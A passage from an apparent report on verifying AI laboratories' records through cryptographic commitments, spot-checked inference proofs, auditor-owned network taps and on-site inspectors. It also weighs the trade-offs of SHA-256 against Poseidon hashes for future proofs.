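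This approach can also avoid most of the proving. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to all the intermediate results of a seven-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The checker then requests a few of the results, and the provider has to reveal them and the weights that produced them. Inspectors inside a sealed facility could see this information safely, so the method suits them better than the public.

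Inspectors need commitments because a laboratory that expects a visit could otherwise prepare a consistent set of false records beforehand. Proofs also depend on inspectors. In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the strongest protection against invented records comes from taps that the auditor owns, and inspectors have to install them, check that no cable bypasses them and return to look for tampering.

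A laboratory's choice of hash affects how much computation later proofs about its log entries will require. By the proposal's estimates, checking one inclusion proof inside a cryptographic proof takes about 100 times as much proving work with SHA-256, an ordinary hash, as with Poseidon, a hash designed for proofs. Proof systems are changing quickly, and nobody knows which format they will use in 2029. A laboratory could log both kinds of hash for each saved copy of the weights and keep the weights, so that it could compute a new commitment if the format changes. It would then have to prove that the new commitment covers the same weights as the old one.
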